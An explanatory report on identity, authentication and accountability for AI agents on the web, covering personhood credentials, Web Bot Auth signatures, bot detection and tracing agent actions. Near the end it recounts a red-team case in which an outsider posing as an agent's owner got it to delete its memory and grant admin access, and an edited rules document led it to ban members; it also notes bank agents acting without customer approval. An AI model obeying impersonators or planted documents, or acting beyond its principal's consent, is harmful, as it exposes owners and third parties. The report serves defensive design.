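The paper received more than 600 responses. NIST followed it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten principles. They cover both consumer and business uses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the principles, each agent should have minimal and temporary access, a log it cannot alter, and its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

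The project has moved slowly. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September NIST's cybersecurity centre outlined a demonstration set in software development. The notice for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still called the project "planned". In mid-November the centre was still collecting comments and referred to a "potential" project on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI). The final product will be a practice guide with example systems, but for now platforms have NIST's principles and no tested design to copy.

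### Counting each person once

Delegation shows that an agent acts for some user, but not that two users are different people. South and colleagues allow a user to be identified by an email account, so if a site allows five agents per user and Ines has three email addresses, she can register fifteen agents. Open registries such as ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for listing agents, have the same weakness because they do not limit how many agents one party may list.

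A site could ask everyone for a passport, but then it would know who all its users are. A personhood credential is meant to avoid this. It proves that its holder is one distinct human without revealing which one. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. An issuer checks that Ines is a real person who does not already have a credential, for example by examining her passport or scanning her iris.
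2. Ines's phone creates a long random secret. The issuer signs the secret in a masked form, so it never sees the secret itself.
3. When Ines joins a site, her phone combines the secret with the site's name and runs the result through a hash function. The output is her pseudonym on that site.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of cryptography that shows that the pseudonym comes from a secret the issuer signed, without revealing the secret or identifying the signature.

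The same secret and the same site name always give the same pseudonym. If Ines tries to join the forum twice, the forum receives the same pseudonym both times and can apply its cap. The shop uses its own site name and gets an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites cannot match their records by comparing pseudonyms. They may still recognise her by her email address, network address or writing.

People also use separate accounts on the same site, for example to ask about an illness without attaching the question to their usual name. A single pseudonym per site would let the site link those accounts. To allow several pseudonyms, the phone could include a number from one to five in the calculation and prove that the number is in that range. Ines would then have five unconnected pseudonyms and could not make a sixth. But if the site suspended one of them for misconduct, it could not find the other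 four. A site that wants suspensions to cover all of an operator's agents needs one pseudonym per person, though it can still let that person show different names to other users.

A personhood credential does not identify the person responsible for an agent. The forum would know that one human is behind five agents, but not whom to contact when they misbehave. South and colleagues suggest combining proof of personhood with delegation, so a site can admit agents that act for verified humans. For most discussion sites, a pseudonym and a working contact address would probably be enough.

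### Power for the issuers

The issuer is the kind of central authority that Douceur considered unavoidable in any large system. If many sites require its credential, anyone it refuses loses access to all of them. This could happen to someone who, through no fault of their own, has no passport. Issuers that use biometrics also hold data, such as iris scans, that people cannot replace after a leak.

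The usual reply is to have several competing issuers, so that a person refused by one can go to another, but this weakens the cap. If a site accepts three issuers that do not compare their records, Ines can get a credential from each and register fifteen agents again. The issuers could prevent this by sharing a list of the people they have checked, but that would create much the same central database that critics fear. A site could accept the weaker limit for posting, where fifteen agents do little harm, and rely on a single issuer for votes.

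Replacement credentials create a similar problem. Somebody who loses a phone needs a new secret, which produces a new pseudonym on every site. The issuer can cancel the old credential, but the person still starts with a clean record. If replacements are easy to get, a suspended user can easily return under a new pseudonym.

### The price of a rented credential

Even if the issuer makes no mistakes, people can let someone else use their credentials. The best evidence comes from Idena, a blockchain that set out to give each person one account, one vote and one share of its rewards. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, in *Compressed to 0*, studied it from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles within two minutes, at the same moment around the world. This comes close to the simultaneous test that Douceur had thought impractical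 at scale. It worked as a test, since bots failed to create accounts and few people could complete it for more than one account. (Puzzles of this type would be much less likely to stop today's models.)

But organisers the paper calls "puppeteers" recruited real people, often for pay, to take the tests and hand over the keys to their accounts. Twenty-three entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022 and received about 48% of the rewards. Idena had tried to prevent account trading by locking a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the key could withdraw that money and destroy the account, and a buyer could never be sure that the seller had not kept a copy. This discouraged sales but did not stop rentals, in which regular payments gave both sides a reason to continue. Two of the three authors hold Idena's tokens, and one of them is a founder, so they had little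 reason to exaggerate the failure.

Idena paid people to take part, which made its accounts worth renting. An ordinary website doesn't pay its users, but a seller who wants good ratings may pay them for the use of their credentials. If each person may have five agents and every agent may vote, an attacker needs 200 people's credentials to get 1,000 votes. At an assumed rent of $10 each, they cost $2,000, or $2 a vote. If each person gets only one vote, however many agents they have, the attacker needs 1,000 credentials and pays $10,000.

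| Rent per credential | 1,000 votes with five per person | 1,000 votes with one per person |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $400 | $2,000 |
| $10 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| $14 | $2,800 | $14,000 |

The lowest and highest rents are taken from Idena, which paid participants between $2 and $14 for about 30 minutes of work per round. These were rewards, not market prices for credentials, so they are only a rough guide to what a willing participant might accept.

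The attacker's cost per vote may be lower, because each credential can be reused. With 200 credentials rented for $2,000, an attacker could cast 1,000 votes on each of ten sites, at 20 cents a vote. The per-site pseudonyms that protect Ines would also prevent the sites from detecting that the same 200 people's credentials were used on all of them.

Sites can discourage people from renting out their credentials by suspending the person behind a misused one. Chan and colleagues similarly expect users to hesitate before lending an agent's ID, since the borrower could damage its reputation. These risks should deter someone who uses the site every day, but someone who has never heard of it has little to lose there.

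Delegation can also put many credentials under one company's control without any rental. If 10,000 customers each verify themselves and authorise a Basket agent, every agent has a different real person behind it, but Basket writes the instructions for all of them. A site that counts customers would give Basket's agents 10,000 votes. The site could require a separate signed permission for each vote, but many customers would probably approve whatever Basket proposed. Giving Basket a single vote, as the model rule does, is safer, and its customers lose little as long as they can still vote themselves.

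## Checking that a request comes from the agent it names

Registration gives a platform a list of agents and operators, but every later request reaches it as text from an unknown computer. Even if Basket has registered KettleFinder, the shop still has to check whether a request sent under that name comes from Basket.

### Why the older signs fail

The user agent string is the weakest sign of which agent sent a request, because any program can copy it. Sites also use the string to adapt their pages to the visitor's browser, so an agent that works through Chrome has a reason to send Chrome's string instead of its own name. Meunier and Major (2026) make both points in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, which argues for a signing protocol called Web Bot Auth.

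An IP address, the number that identifies a computer's connection to the internet, is harder to fake because the site sends its reply there. Google publishes the address ranges that some of its agents use, and the host names that a site should find when it looks up those addresses. This works well for a company with its own network. A smaller operator usually rents computers from a cloud company, which lists the addresses as its own and may give them to another customer the next day. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and slow, and the block may have a bad reputation because of its previous user.

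Basket could instead agree on a secret with each site and have its agent send it with every request. This works with a few partners, but with 10,000 shops, Basket would have to arrange 10,000 secrets and replace them regularly. If it used the same secret everywhere, any shop, or anyone who broke into one, could pose as Basket at all the others.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces the shared secret with a digital signature that any site can check. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, formed a working group that October and has since adopted the draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. The adopted version dates from 1 September 2026 and is not yet a standard. The group's charter, in the IETF's *WG Action* (2025), set April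 2026 as the date for submitting a finished specification.

For Basket's agent, the process runs as follows:

1. **Basket creates a key pair.** The private key stays on Basket's servers and produces signatures. The public key can check those signatures but cannot produce them.
2. **Basket publishes the public key.** It puts the key in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed path on its own website. The file can also give the dates between which each key is valid.
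3. **The agent signs its request.** Its software lists selected parts of the request, such as the shop's host name, and signs the list with the private key. It then adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request.
4. **The shop fetches the public key.** One of the headers contains the address of Basket's website. Unless the shop already has a current copy of the directory, it downloads one over an encrypted connection, which shows that the file came from that website.
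5. **The shop checks the signature.** It rebuilds the list from the request it received and tests the signature with the public key. If anyone changed a signed part on the way, the test fails.

Basket and the shop need no earlier contact, and the shop cannot use the public key to pose as Basket elsewhere. The fourth step creates a risk for the shop, because the shop downloads the file from an address that a stranger chooses. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the file's size and how long they wait for it, and to refuse addresses inside their own network.

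Here is a request for a product page. The three dots mark omitted characters, and in a real request the whole Signature-Input header would be on one line.

```
GET /kettles/42 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://basket.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126700;
    keyid="h7Tq2mWc...";tag="web-bot-auth"
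Signature: sig1=:kX9vQ2Lr...:
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET`, `/kettles/42` and `Host` | An ordinary request for one page at the shop |
| `Signature-Agent` | The website where Basket publishes its keys |
| `sig1` | A label that connects the three headers, since a request can have several signatures |
| `"@authority" "@method" "@path"` | Signed parts: the shop's host name, the type of request and the page |
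| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | Also signed: Basket's address, so nobody can substitute another |
| `created` and `expires` | Times in seconds since the start of 1970: noon UTC on 1 December 2026, and five minutes later |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, which shows the shop which key in the directory to use |
| `tag` | The purpose of the signature |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

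The check has three possible outcomes. A request is verified if everything matches, invalid if the signature or its dates fail, and unverified if the shop cannot decide, for example because Basket's website is down. Meunier and Major recommend treating an unverified request as one signal among others, since a failed download is no evidence against the sender. They take the same view of requests with no signature, which are the majority. An agent that poses as a person can leave the headers out.

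### Reusing a captured signature

The protocol allows weaker signatures than the one in the example above. A signature may cover just the host name and the agent's address, in which case it is valid for any page, any type of request and any content at that host until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, but an attacker who captured a 24-hour signature as soon as it was created and sent one request per second could make 86,400 requests that all appear to come from Basket. A five-minute lifetime would reduce that to 300.

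Signing the method and path limits the attacker to one type of request on one page. A nonce, a random value that the site accepts only once, can stop repeats altogether if the site records the values it has seen. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison recorded a request from ChatGPT's agent that did more than the minimum. Its signature covered the host, method and path, included a nonce and expired after an hour.

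None of these parts covers the body of a request, which normally contains a review's text and star rating. Someone who intercepted Basket's signed review could change five stars to one, and the signature would still pass. To prevent this, the agent has to add a hash of the body in another header and sign that header too. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. A platform that accepts posts, votes or ratings from agents should require it, and the protocol lets a site refuse a request and list the parts the agent needs to sign.

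### Tying the signature to the connection

Encryption keeps ordinary eavesdroppers from capturing a signed request. However, many sites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers receive and decrypt visitors' requests on the site's behalf. In *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, slides for the working group's November 2025 meeting, Hoyland and Patton consider a site that uses two CDNs. The first receives a signed request and sends a copy to the second, where the signature passes because the host name is the same. A nonce does not prevent this, because the second CDN has not seen it before and the two do not share their records.

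Their remedy, set out in Hoyland and Patton's *HTTP Signature Component for TLS Channel Binding* (2025), uses TLS, which encrypts web connections. The two ends of a TLS connection can derive a value that nobody else knows. If the agent also signs this value, the copied request fails because the connection between the two CDNs has a different value.

Genuine requests can fail for the same reason. If an agent's traffic passes through a proxy that decrypts and forwards it, the agent signs the value for its connection to the proxy, but the site sees a different one. Benjamin (2025), writing from a Chromium address on the IETF's HTTP mailing list, raised a more basic objection. He argued that the signing standard is complicated because signatures have to remain valid after passing through intermediaries, and that this effort seems wasted if each signature works on only one connection. He suggested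 looking at a standard that signs the connection itself.

The working group did not settle the matter in November 2025. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, several participants wanted to define the problem first, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS, in which the agent proves its identity when the connection opens. The September 2026 draft does not change TLS. It only advises proxies not to replay signatures to other companies that serve the same site, which will not stop a dishonest proxy.

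The risk is probably small for most sites, since a dishonest CDN could already read and alter the traffic it handles for them. The risk would matter more if sites charged agents for access. A million replayed requests would add $20,000 to an operator's bill at $0.02 per request, the price in Hoyland and Patton's example.

### Genuine signatures under the wrong name

A careless site can attribute a correctly signed request to the wrong agent. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at her own address and sends the shop an ordinary signed request. The shop saves her key under its fingerprint alone. She then signs a second request with the same key but gives Basket's address in the Signature-Agent header. The shop finds the key by its fingerprint, confirms the signature and attributes the request to Basket. Basket cannot detect or stop this, because the shop never downloads Basket's directory. Meunier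 and Major therefore require sites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

Hoyland pointed out at the November meeting that anyone can also publish someone else's public key at their own address. The copy does not let them sign anything, and they cannot put their own address on Basket's requests, because the signature covers the address.

A stolen private key is more serious, because the thief can sign as Basket. Basket can remove the key from its directory, but the protocol includes no way to alert sites, which keep accepting the key until their saved copies expire. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could impersonate Basket for up to a day after Basket removes the key.

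### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a holder of a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the message. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission for the request. It also does not prove that the signer sent this particular copy, because someone else could have replayed a signed message.

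In the kettle example, the shop has to learn from some other source that the address belongs to Basket. A fraudster who registers a similar-looking domain can publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The signature also doesn't show whether Ines wanted the kettle, which is what the delegation tokens described earlier are for. To avoid the problem of a shared key, Meunier and Major recommend that an operator use separate keys and directories for agents it wants sites to tell apart. Cloudflare reports that the team behind Amazon's AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, wants each customer to sign separately for this reason.

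Web Bot Auth does not stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, and is not designed to. It is meant for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. A new address may not require a new domain. The protocol also accepts key files at ordinary paths on a website and treats each path as a separate identifier, so one domain could hold a thousand identifiers. A site could apply its limits to the whole domain, but it would then penalise unrelated customers of the same hosting service. The protocol therefore helps an honest agent build a reputation but offers almost no protection against a Sybil attack or an operator returning after a suspension.

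### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, according to the company's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Cloudflare signs requests from its Browser Rendering service. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* also lists ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members of the company's "signed agents" category. These services run browsers for their customers, so the signature identifies the service, not the customer who gave the instructions.

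Google is more cautious. It added instructions for site owners in May 2026, but its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* covers only some requests from Google-Agent, the name that Google's hosted agents use. A site that rejected every unsigned Google-Agent request would therefore turn away genuine ones, and Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, host names and user agent strings. Google also suggests that a site needing to respond quickly can answer first, check the signature afterwards and penalise later requests if the check fails. That is reasonable for showing a page but risky for a purchase, which may be hard to undo.

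Network and security companies do most of the checking. According to OpenAI, Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify its signatures automatically. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), added support for verifying agents' signatures to its web firewall in November 2025 and lets verified agents through by default. A signature is no evidence of good behaviour, so a site that uses this default still needs its own rules on what an admitted agent may do, such as whether it may vote.

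A site can also check signatures itself. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek built a check for ChatGPT's signatures into their own gateway. They describe several small mistakes that can make it fail, including leaving the query (the part of an address after a question mark) in the signed path and assuming the signed parts always come in the same order. They found mismatches by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's published code and comparing the results. A company with engineers can manage this, but a volunteer-run forum will more likely leave the work to its CDN.

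### Do network companies become gatekeepers?

The protocol lets any operator publish a key and any site check it, but the companies that check signatures for other sites keep their own lists of agents. Cloudflare, in its *Web Bot Auth* documentation, tells operators to use a key they have registered with Cloudflare, and Vercel verifies bots from a directory it curates. A small operator could sign every request correctly and still count as unknown on sites that rely on such a list.

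Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* objects that Cloudflare alone decides which AI bots go on a block list that affects a large share of the web. Cloudflare also has AI products, so it could have an interest in keeping a competitor out. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts signed requests as the right long-term method but objects to Cloudflare being both judge and entry point.

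Some members of the working group had wider doubts. Daniel Gillmor worried that if a Consumer Reports bot had to identify itself when checking the prices an anonymous shopper would see, a shop could block it or show it different prices. He also argued that if sites keep trying to block unwanted bots and the bots' operators keep trying to evade them, the main effect of Web Bot Auth would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was a good substitute for judging a bot's behaviour. Mark Nottingham, who had set out the original case for the work, acknowledged that established bots could gain an advantage as their reputations grew. The group's charter requires it to address effects on the openness of the web and to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

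Cloudflare replies that anyone can implement these standards, and in *Building an open Agentic Internet* it calls itself "one option, not the whole stack". It has also proposed a shared format for lists of agents. The June 2026 version, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), lets anyone publish a list of addresses, each leading to a "card" with an agent's name, contact details and purpose. Operators write these cards themselves, so a list is only as reliable as the checks its publisher makes. Sites can switch lists because the format is open, but a site that never changes its CDN's default settings will still depend on the CDN's choices.

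In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets sites admit bots and limit their request rate without linking a request to its sender. The agenda for the working group's July meeting gave the proposal 40 minutes, the same as the signing protocol (IETF, 2026). Anonymity would suit the price-checking bot, but a platform that has to answer complaints about a review needs to know which agent posted it.

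A platform can use both approaches. It could leave public pages open to unsigned visitors, within ordinary limits on traffic, and require a signature when a declared agent posts, buys or rates. If an agent is missing from its CDN's list, the platform could check the key directly and compare the address with its own register of operators. A small operator would then need approval from the platform but not from Cloudflare.

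## Detecting agents that pose as people and outsiders who pose as owners

An agent that poses as a person can omit the signature that Web Bot Auth relies on. Ordinary visitors don't sign their requests either, so a missing signature doesn't distinguish the agent from them. The platform has to use other traces to work out whether a person or a program is operating the browser.

### Traces in the browser

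A site can collect technical details about a browser that loads its pages, such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the encryption methods the browser offers. Together these details form a fingerprint, although several visitors may share the same one. A short program on the page can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

| Trace | What may reveal an agent | Why it weakens in the user's own browser |
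|---|---|---|
| Network address | The request comes from a data centre | The agent shares the user's home or office connection |
| Browser and device | Rare or contradictory traits | The traits are those of the user's real computer |
| Cookies | The browser has no history with the site | The agent can inherit the user's cookies and login |
| Typing, mouse and scrolling | The pointer jumps straight to a button, or text appears all at once | This still helps, but people also paste text, and developers can make agents act more like people |
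| Timing and navigation | Actions come at regular intervals or follow an unusually direct route | The user may do part of the session in person |
| Writing style | Many posts share the same phrasing | An operator can ask for another style, and people use AI to edit their own posts |

Agents that run on a company's servers are the easiest to recognise. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit test websites. ChatGPT's agent always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the study did. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that the same agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, whereas the Mac shortcut is Command+V.

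Few of these clues remain when an agent works in the user's own browser. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, so it shares the user's network address and can use cookies from earlier visits. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed every defence that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including two CAPTCHA services, a computational puzzle and Cloudflare's free tools. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, also passed them all. The researchers tested both agents from university connections, whose good reputation may have helped.

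### Near-perfect scores in small tests

Behaviour is harder to disguise than a network address. Wang and colleagues asked seven agents and 56 students to book a flight, shop and reply to a forum thread on a website built for the study. All the agents moved the pointer directly to the place they clicked, while the students left a continuous trail of pointer movements. The students also typed more slowly and less evenly. A classifier trained on such differences scored more than 0.999 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Adding browser traits raised the score to 1.

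When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Some of the errors may have come from confusing one agent with another, which matters less to a site that only wants to separate agents from people. With browser traits included, the score stayed above 0.93, but this probably overstates how well the method works because the same computers appeared in training and testing.

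The test was also too small to show how often the classifier would wrongly flag a real person. The researchers recorded 546 human sessions and kept a fifth of the data for testing, so the test included about 109 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would have a one-in-three chance of flagging none of them.

Other studies have similar limits. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, separated six agents from 30 human participants with 100% accuracy, but did not test whether the method still works after a developer updates its agent. Fayolle and colleagues reached 99.3% accuracy using only network and browser traits, but all their human visits came from two Linux laptops, and a large site's visitors use far more varied equipment. A site should treat the accuracy figures published by companies that sell bot detection as claims from controlled tests,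 and ask how many real customers the product wrongly flagged.

Detectors also need time to collect enough activity to be accurate. In Kang and colleagues' test, the F1 score was only about 0.6 after a visitor's first three requests. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to approach its best performance. That may be soon enough to stop a purchase, but a vote takes one click, so a site may have to count votes provisionally and remove some later.

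Existing products performed worse than the research classifiers. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, probably because it identified itself. The test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

Developers can also build agents to avoid detection. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an agent they made for stress tests evaded the detectors they tried, although the time between its actions was still a possible clue.

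### Why a flag should not trigger a ban

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people if most visitors are human. Suppose undeclared agents account for 2% of a site's one million sessions, and the detector flags 95% of agent sessions and 1% of human ones. It catches 19,000 agent sessions and misses 1,000, but it also flags 9,800 human sessions, so about a third of the flagged sessions are human.

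The result depends heavily on two numbers that the site may not know, which are the share of agents in its traffic and the rate of false alarms:

| Share of undeclared agents | People wrongly flagged | Agent sessions flagged | Human sessions flagged | Human share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 34% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 980 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1,900 | 9,980 | 84% |

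An automatic ban would be even harsher on regular users, because each visit gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. If errors were random, someone who visited 50 times would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, errors probably affect the same people repeatedly. For example, a detector that relies on mouse movement might flag almost every visit by someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability.

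A second check reduces the harm considerably. Suppose the site asks every flagged visitor to confirm through a registered phone, and 80% of the agents but only 5% of the people fail. The site would then restrict 15,200 agent sessions and 490 human ones, so human sessions would make up about 3% of those restricted. The check would only interrupt the other 9,310 human sessions.

Requiring a person to confirm on a phone works best against an operator with thousands of accounts, who would need a phone and a person for each one. It works badly against an agent in its user's own session, because the user can confirm and let the agent continue. A confirmation shows that a person is available, but not that the person wrote the review or chose the rating.

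The response should therefore depend on how easily the site can undo it. A site can set a vote aside while it checks and restore it later, or ask for confirmation before a purchase. It should ban an account only with further evidence, such as a failed confirmation or links to suspended accounts, and it should let the user appeal to a person.

### Agents inside bank accounts

In October 2026, Axios reported that US banks had found third-party agents operating inside customers' accounts. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, customers had given most of the agents their passwords. Others appeared to act without the customer's approval, for example by calling the bank with a complaint. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money.

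Sources disagree on how well banks can detect such agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* states that a bank's systems cannot tell an agent with the customer's password from the customer. Gulf News reports that a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. Each claim may be true of different agents, since an agent that logs in from a data centre is much easier to notice than one in the customer's own browser. Charles Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move money each week, but that figure leaves out any attempts it fails to recognise.

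A bank that recognises an agent must still work out what the customer wanted. A senior bank official told Axios that banks have trouble telling whether an agent is acting for the customer or has gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Banks cannot tell from browser traces, because an agent may make the same clicks whether or not the customer approved the transfer.

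Three of the four institutions that National Law Review compared chose to block agents, while Wells Fargo changed its terms:

| Institution | Response | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said on 13 October that outside agents may not act inside customer accounts | Read-only access to data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Said on 16 October that it blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Planned connections for information only |
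| Citigroup | Said on 16 October that third-party agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only access through approved services |
| Wells Fargo | Did not block agents outright, but changed its terms from 24 November | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents, although it said it had seen no rogue ones, and Bank of America restricted outside agents' access, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

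A read-only connection to a bank account avoids much of the detection problem. The agent gets its own credential, so the bank knows it is dealing with software and can refuse any request to move money. But a customer who wants an agent to pay bills gains nothing from read-only access and may keep sharing a password.

The banks' terms also shift the cost of detection failures to customers. Wells Fargo treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. From January 2027, JPMorgan's terms will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access, even though the bank prohibits such access. If an agent gets past JPMorgan's checks and makes an unwanted transfer, the customer could bear the loss, though IBTimes UK notes that responsibility would also depend on the law and the circumstances.

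### Undeclared AI accounts on r/changemyview

Discussion sites usually have much less information about their users than banks do. On r/changemyview, a Reddit community, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich used this community to test, without telling its members, how well AI-written comments persuade people.

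The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder. Some accounts had invented life stories, and Sharwood reports in The Register that their personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

Reddit's spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers created, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling the account holder. The shadowbans are weak evidence that Reddit could detect AI writing, because a spam filter can react to a new account's posting pattern without detecting that an AI wrote the text. The accounts averaged about one comment a day or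 fewer, so a limit on posting speed would not have caught them.

The moderators learned of the experiment from a message they received in March 2025, and the researchers gave them a list of accounts. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators told the community in late April. Reddit's chief legal officer said that neither the moderators nor the company had known about it beforehand. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, he also said that Reddit had banned all the accounts and would improve its detection.

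The experiment measured persuasion, not how often people recognise AI accounts. Some readers may have suspected something without saying so. Still, the project ran for about four months in an actively moderated community, and the moderators found out only because somebody told them. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so such accounts are probably at least as hard to recognise today.

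Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that people reviewed the AI's comments before posting them. This would limit what a detector could do, because when a person pastes an AI's text into an ordinary browser, the mouse and keyboard traces are human and only the writing can reveal the AI. Writing is weak evidence, since a comment may be only a few sentences long and many people use AI to translate or polish their own arguments.

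If a person approved each comment, these accounts would fall outside the definition of an agent in the model rule proposed earlier. A site that wants to keep them out needs a separate rule against undisclosed AI-written comments or invented personal histories.

### Outsiders who pose as an agent's owner

An openly declared agent can still cause harm if it obeys the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider took over an agent by using its owner's name. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had long-term memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. One researcher repeatedly asked someone else's agent for sensitive information about other users. The agent refused and told the researcher to contact its owner.

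The researcher then changed their Discord display name to the owner's. Each Discord account also has a permanent user ID. In the same channel, the agent noticed that the ID did not belong to the owner and refused again.

But when the researcher used the borrowed name in a new private channel, the agent accepted it. The agent could not see the earlier conversation there, and it relied on the name and the tone of the messages. It followed instructions to shut down, delete the files that held its memory and settings, and give the researcher administrative access. This single case shows that the attack can work, but not how often it would succeed against other agents.

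Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every new channel. This helps only on Discord, and they warn that other services may not offer a stable ID. They see stronger protection in cryptographic proof or in multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone.

Wherever possible, ordinary software should compare the sender's ID with the owner's before a message reaches the model. A model that does this itself might still accept a persuasive story about why the owner is writing from a different account. Software can reject a restricted command from the wrong ID however convincing the message. For serious and unusual actions, such as deleting the agent's memory or changing its owner, it can also require confirmation outside the conversation.

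In the kettle example, suppose someone writes to Basket's shopping agent, claims to be Ines and gives a new delivery address. Basket should ask Ines to log in to her existing account and confirm the change there. Knowing her name, her last order or her style of writing should not be enough. A platform can help by attaching the sender's permanent ID to each message it delivers to an agent, and by requiring the current owner's login before it transfers an agent's account.

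Checking who sent a message does not protect an agent that takes instructions from documents. In another test, a researcher persuaded the same agent to help write rules for its Discord server and to save a link to them. The researcher, who could still edit the rules, later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, the agent removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. Nobody had to pose as the owner, because the agent treated the document as authoritative. Software that required the owner's confirmation before removing any member would have stopped this attack as well.

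## Tracing an action to an agent and a responsible party

The checks described so far take place before or during an action. If someone complains later, the platform has to trace the action from its own records to the agent, and then to whoever is responsible for the agent. Suppose a rival seller complains that the five-star kettle review is fake, and Basket replies that it never told an agent to write one. To judge the complaint, the shop needs several records, some of which are held by other parties.

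### From the review to the people behind it

| Link | Record needed | Who normally holds it | How the link breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action to account | Log entry with the review's text, time and account | The shop | The shop deleted the entry or never kept it |
| Account to credential | The token or signature that came with the request | The shop | Several agents share one key, or a thief used it |
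| Credential to session | Login record with start and end times | The shop | One token stays valid for months of unrelated work |
| Session to instance | Log of which copy sent which request | Basket | A sub-agent did the work, or Basket deleted the log |
| Instance to operator | Registration, hosting and payment details | The shop, the hosting company, the AI laboratory | The operator registered anonymously or under a false name |
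| Instance to principal | Ines's instructions and any permission she signed | Basket, Ines, her identity provider | The permission is too vague to settle what she wanted |

The shop can usually establish the first three links itself. For the rest, it depends heavily on Basket, which may be at fault and has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself. The shop should save its own records as soon as the complaint arrives and ask Basket to do the same. If Basket deletes its logs after 30 days and the complaint arrives on day 31, the shop may be able to trace the action to the company but not to the instance.

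When agent instances share a key, the times in the logs can help show which one acted. Suppose Basket's agents post 20,000 reviews a day with one key, or about one every four seconds. If both companies' clocks agree to the second, the time of a review will often identify a single instance. If Basket records only the minute, about 14 instances could have posted it. If both companies stored the same request number for each review, they could identify the instance without comparing times.

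Sub-agents add a step to the tracing. If the instance that took Ines's order passed the review to a second instance, the second instance's log contains an instruction from another agent and nothing from Ines. The investigator also needs the first instance's log and a record that connects the two.

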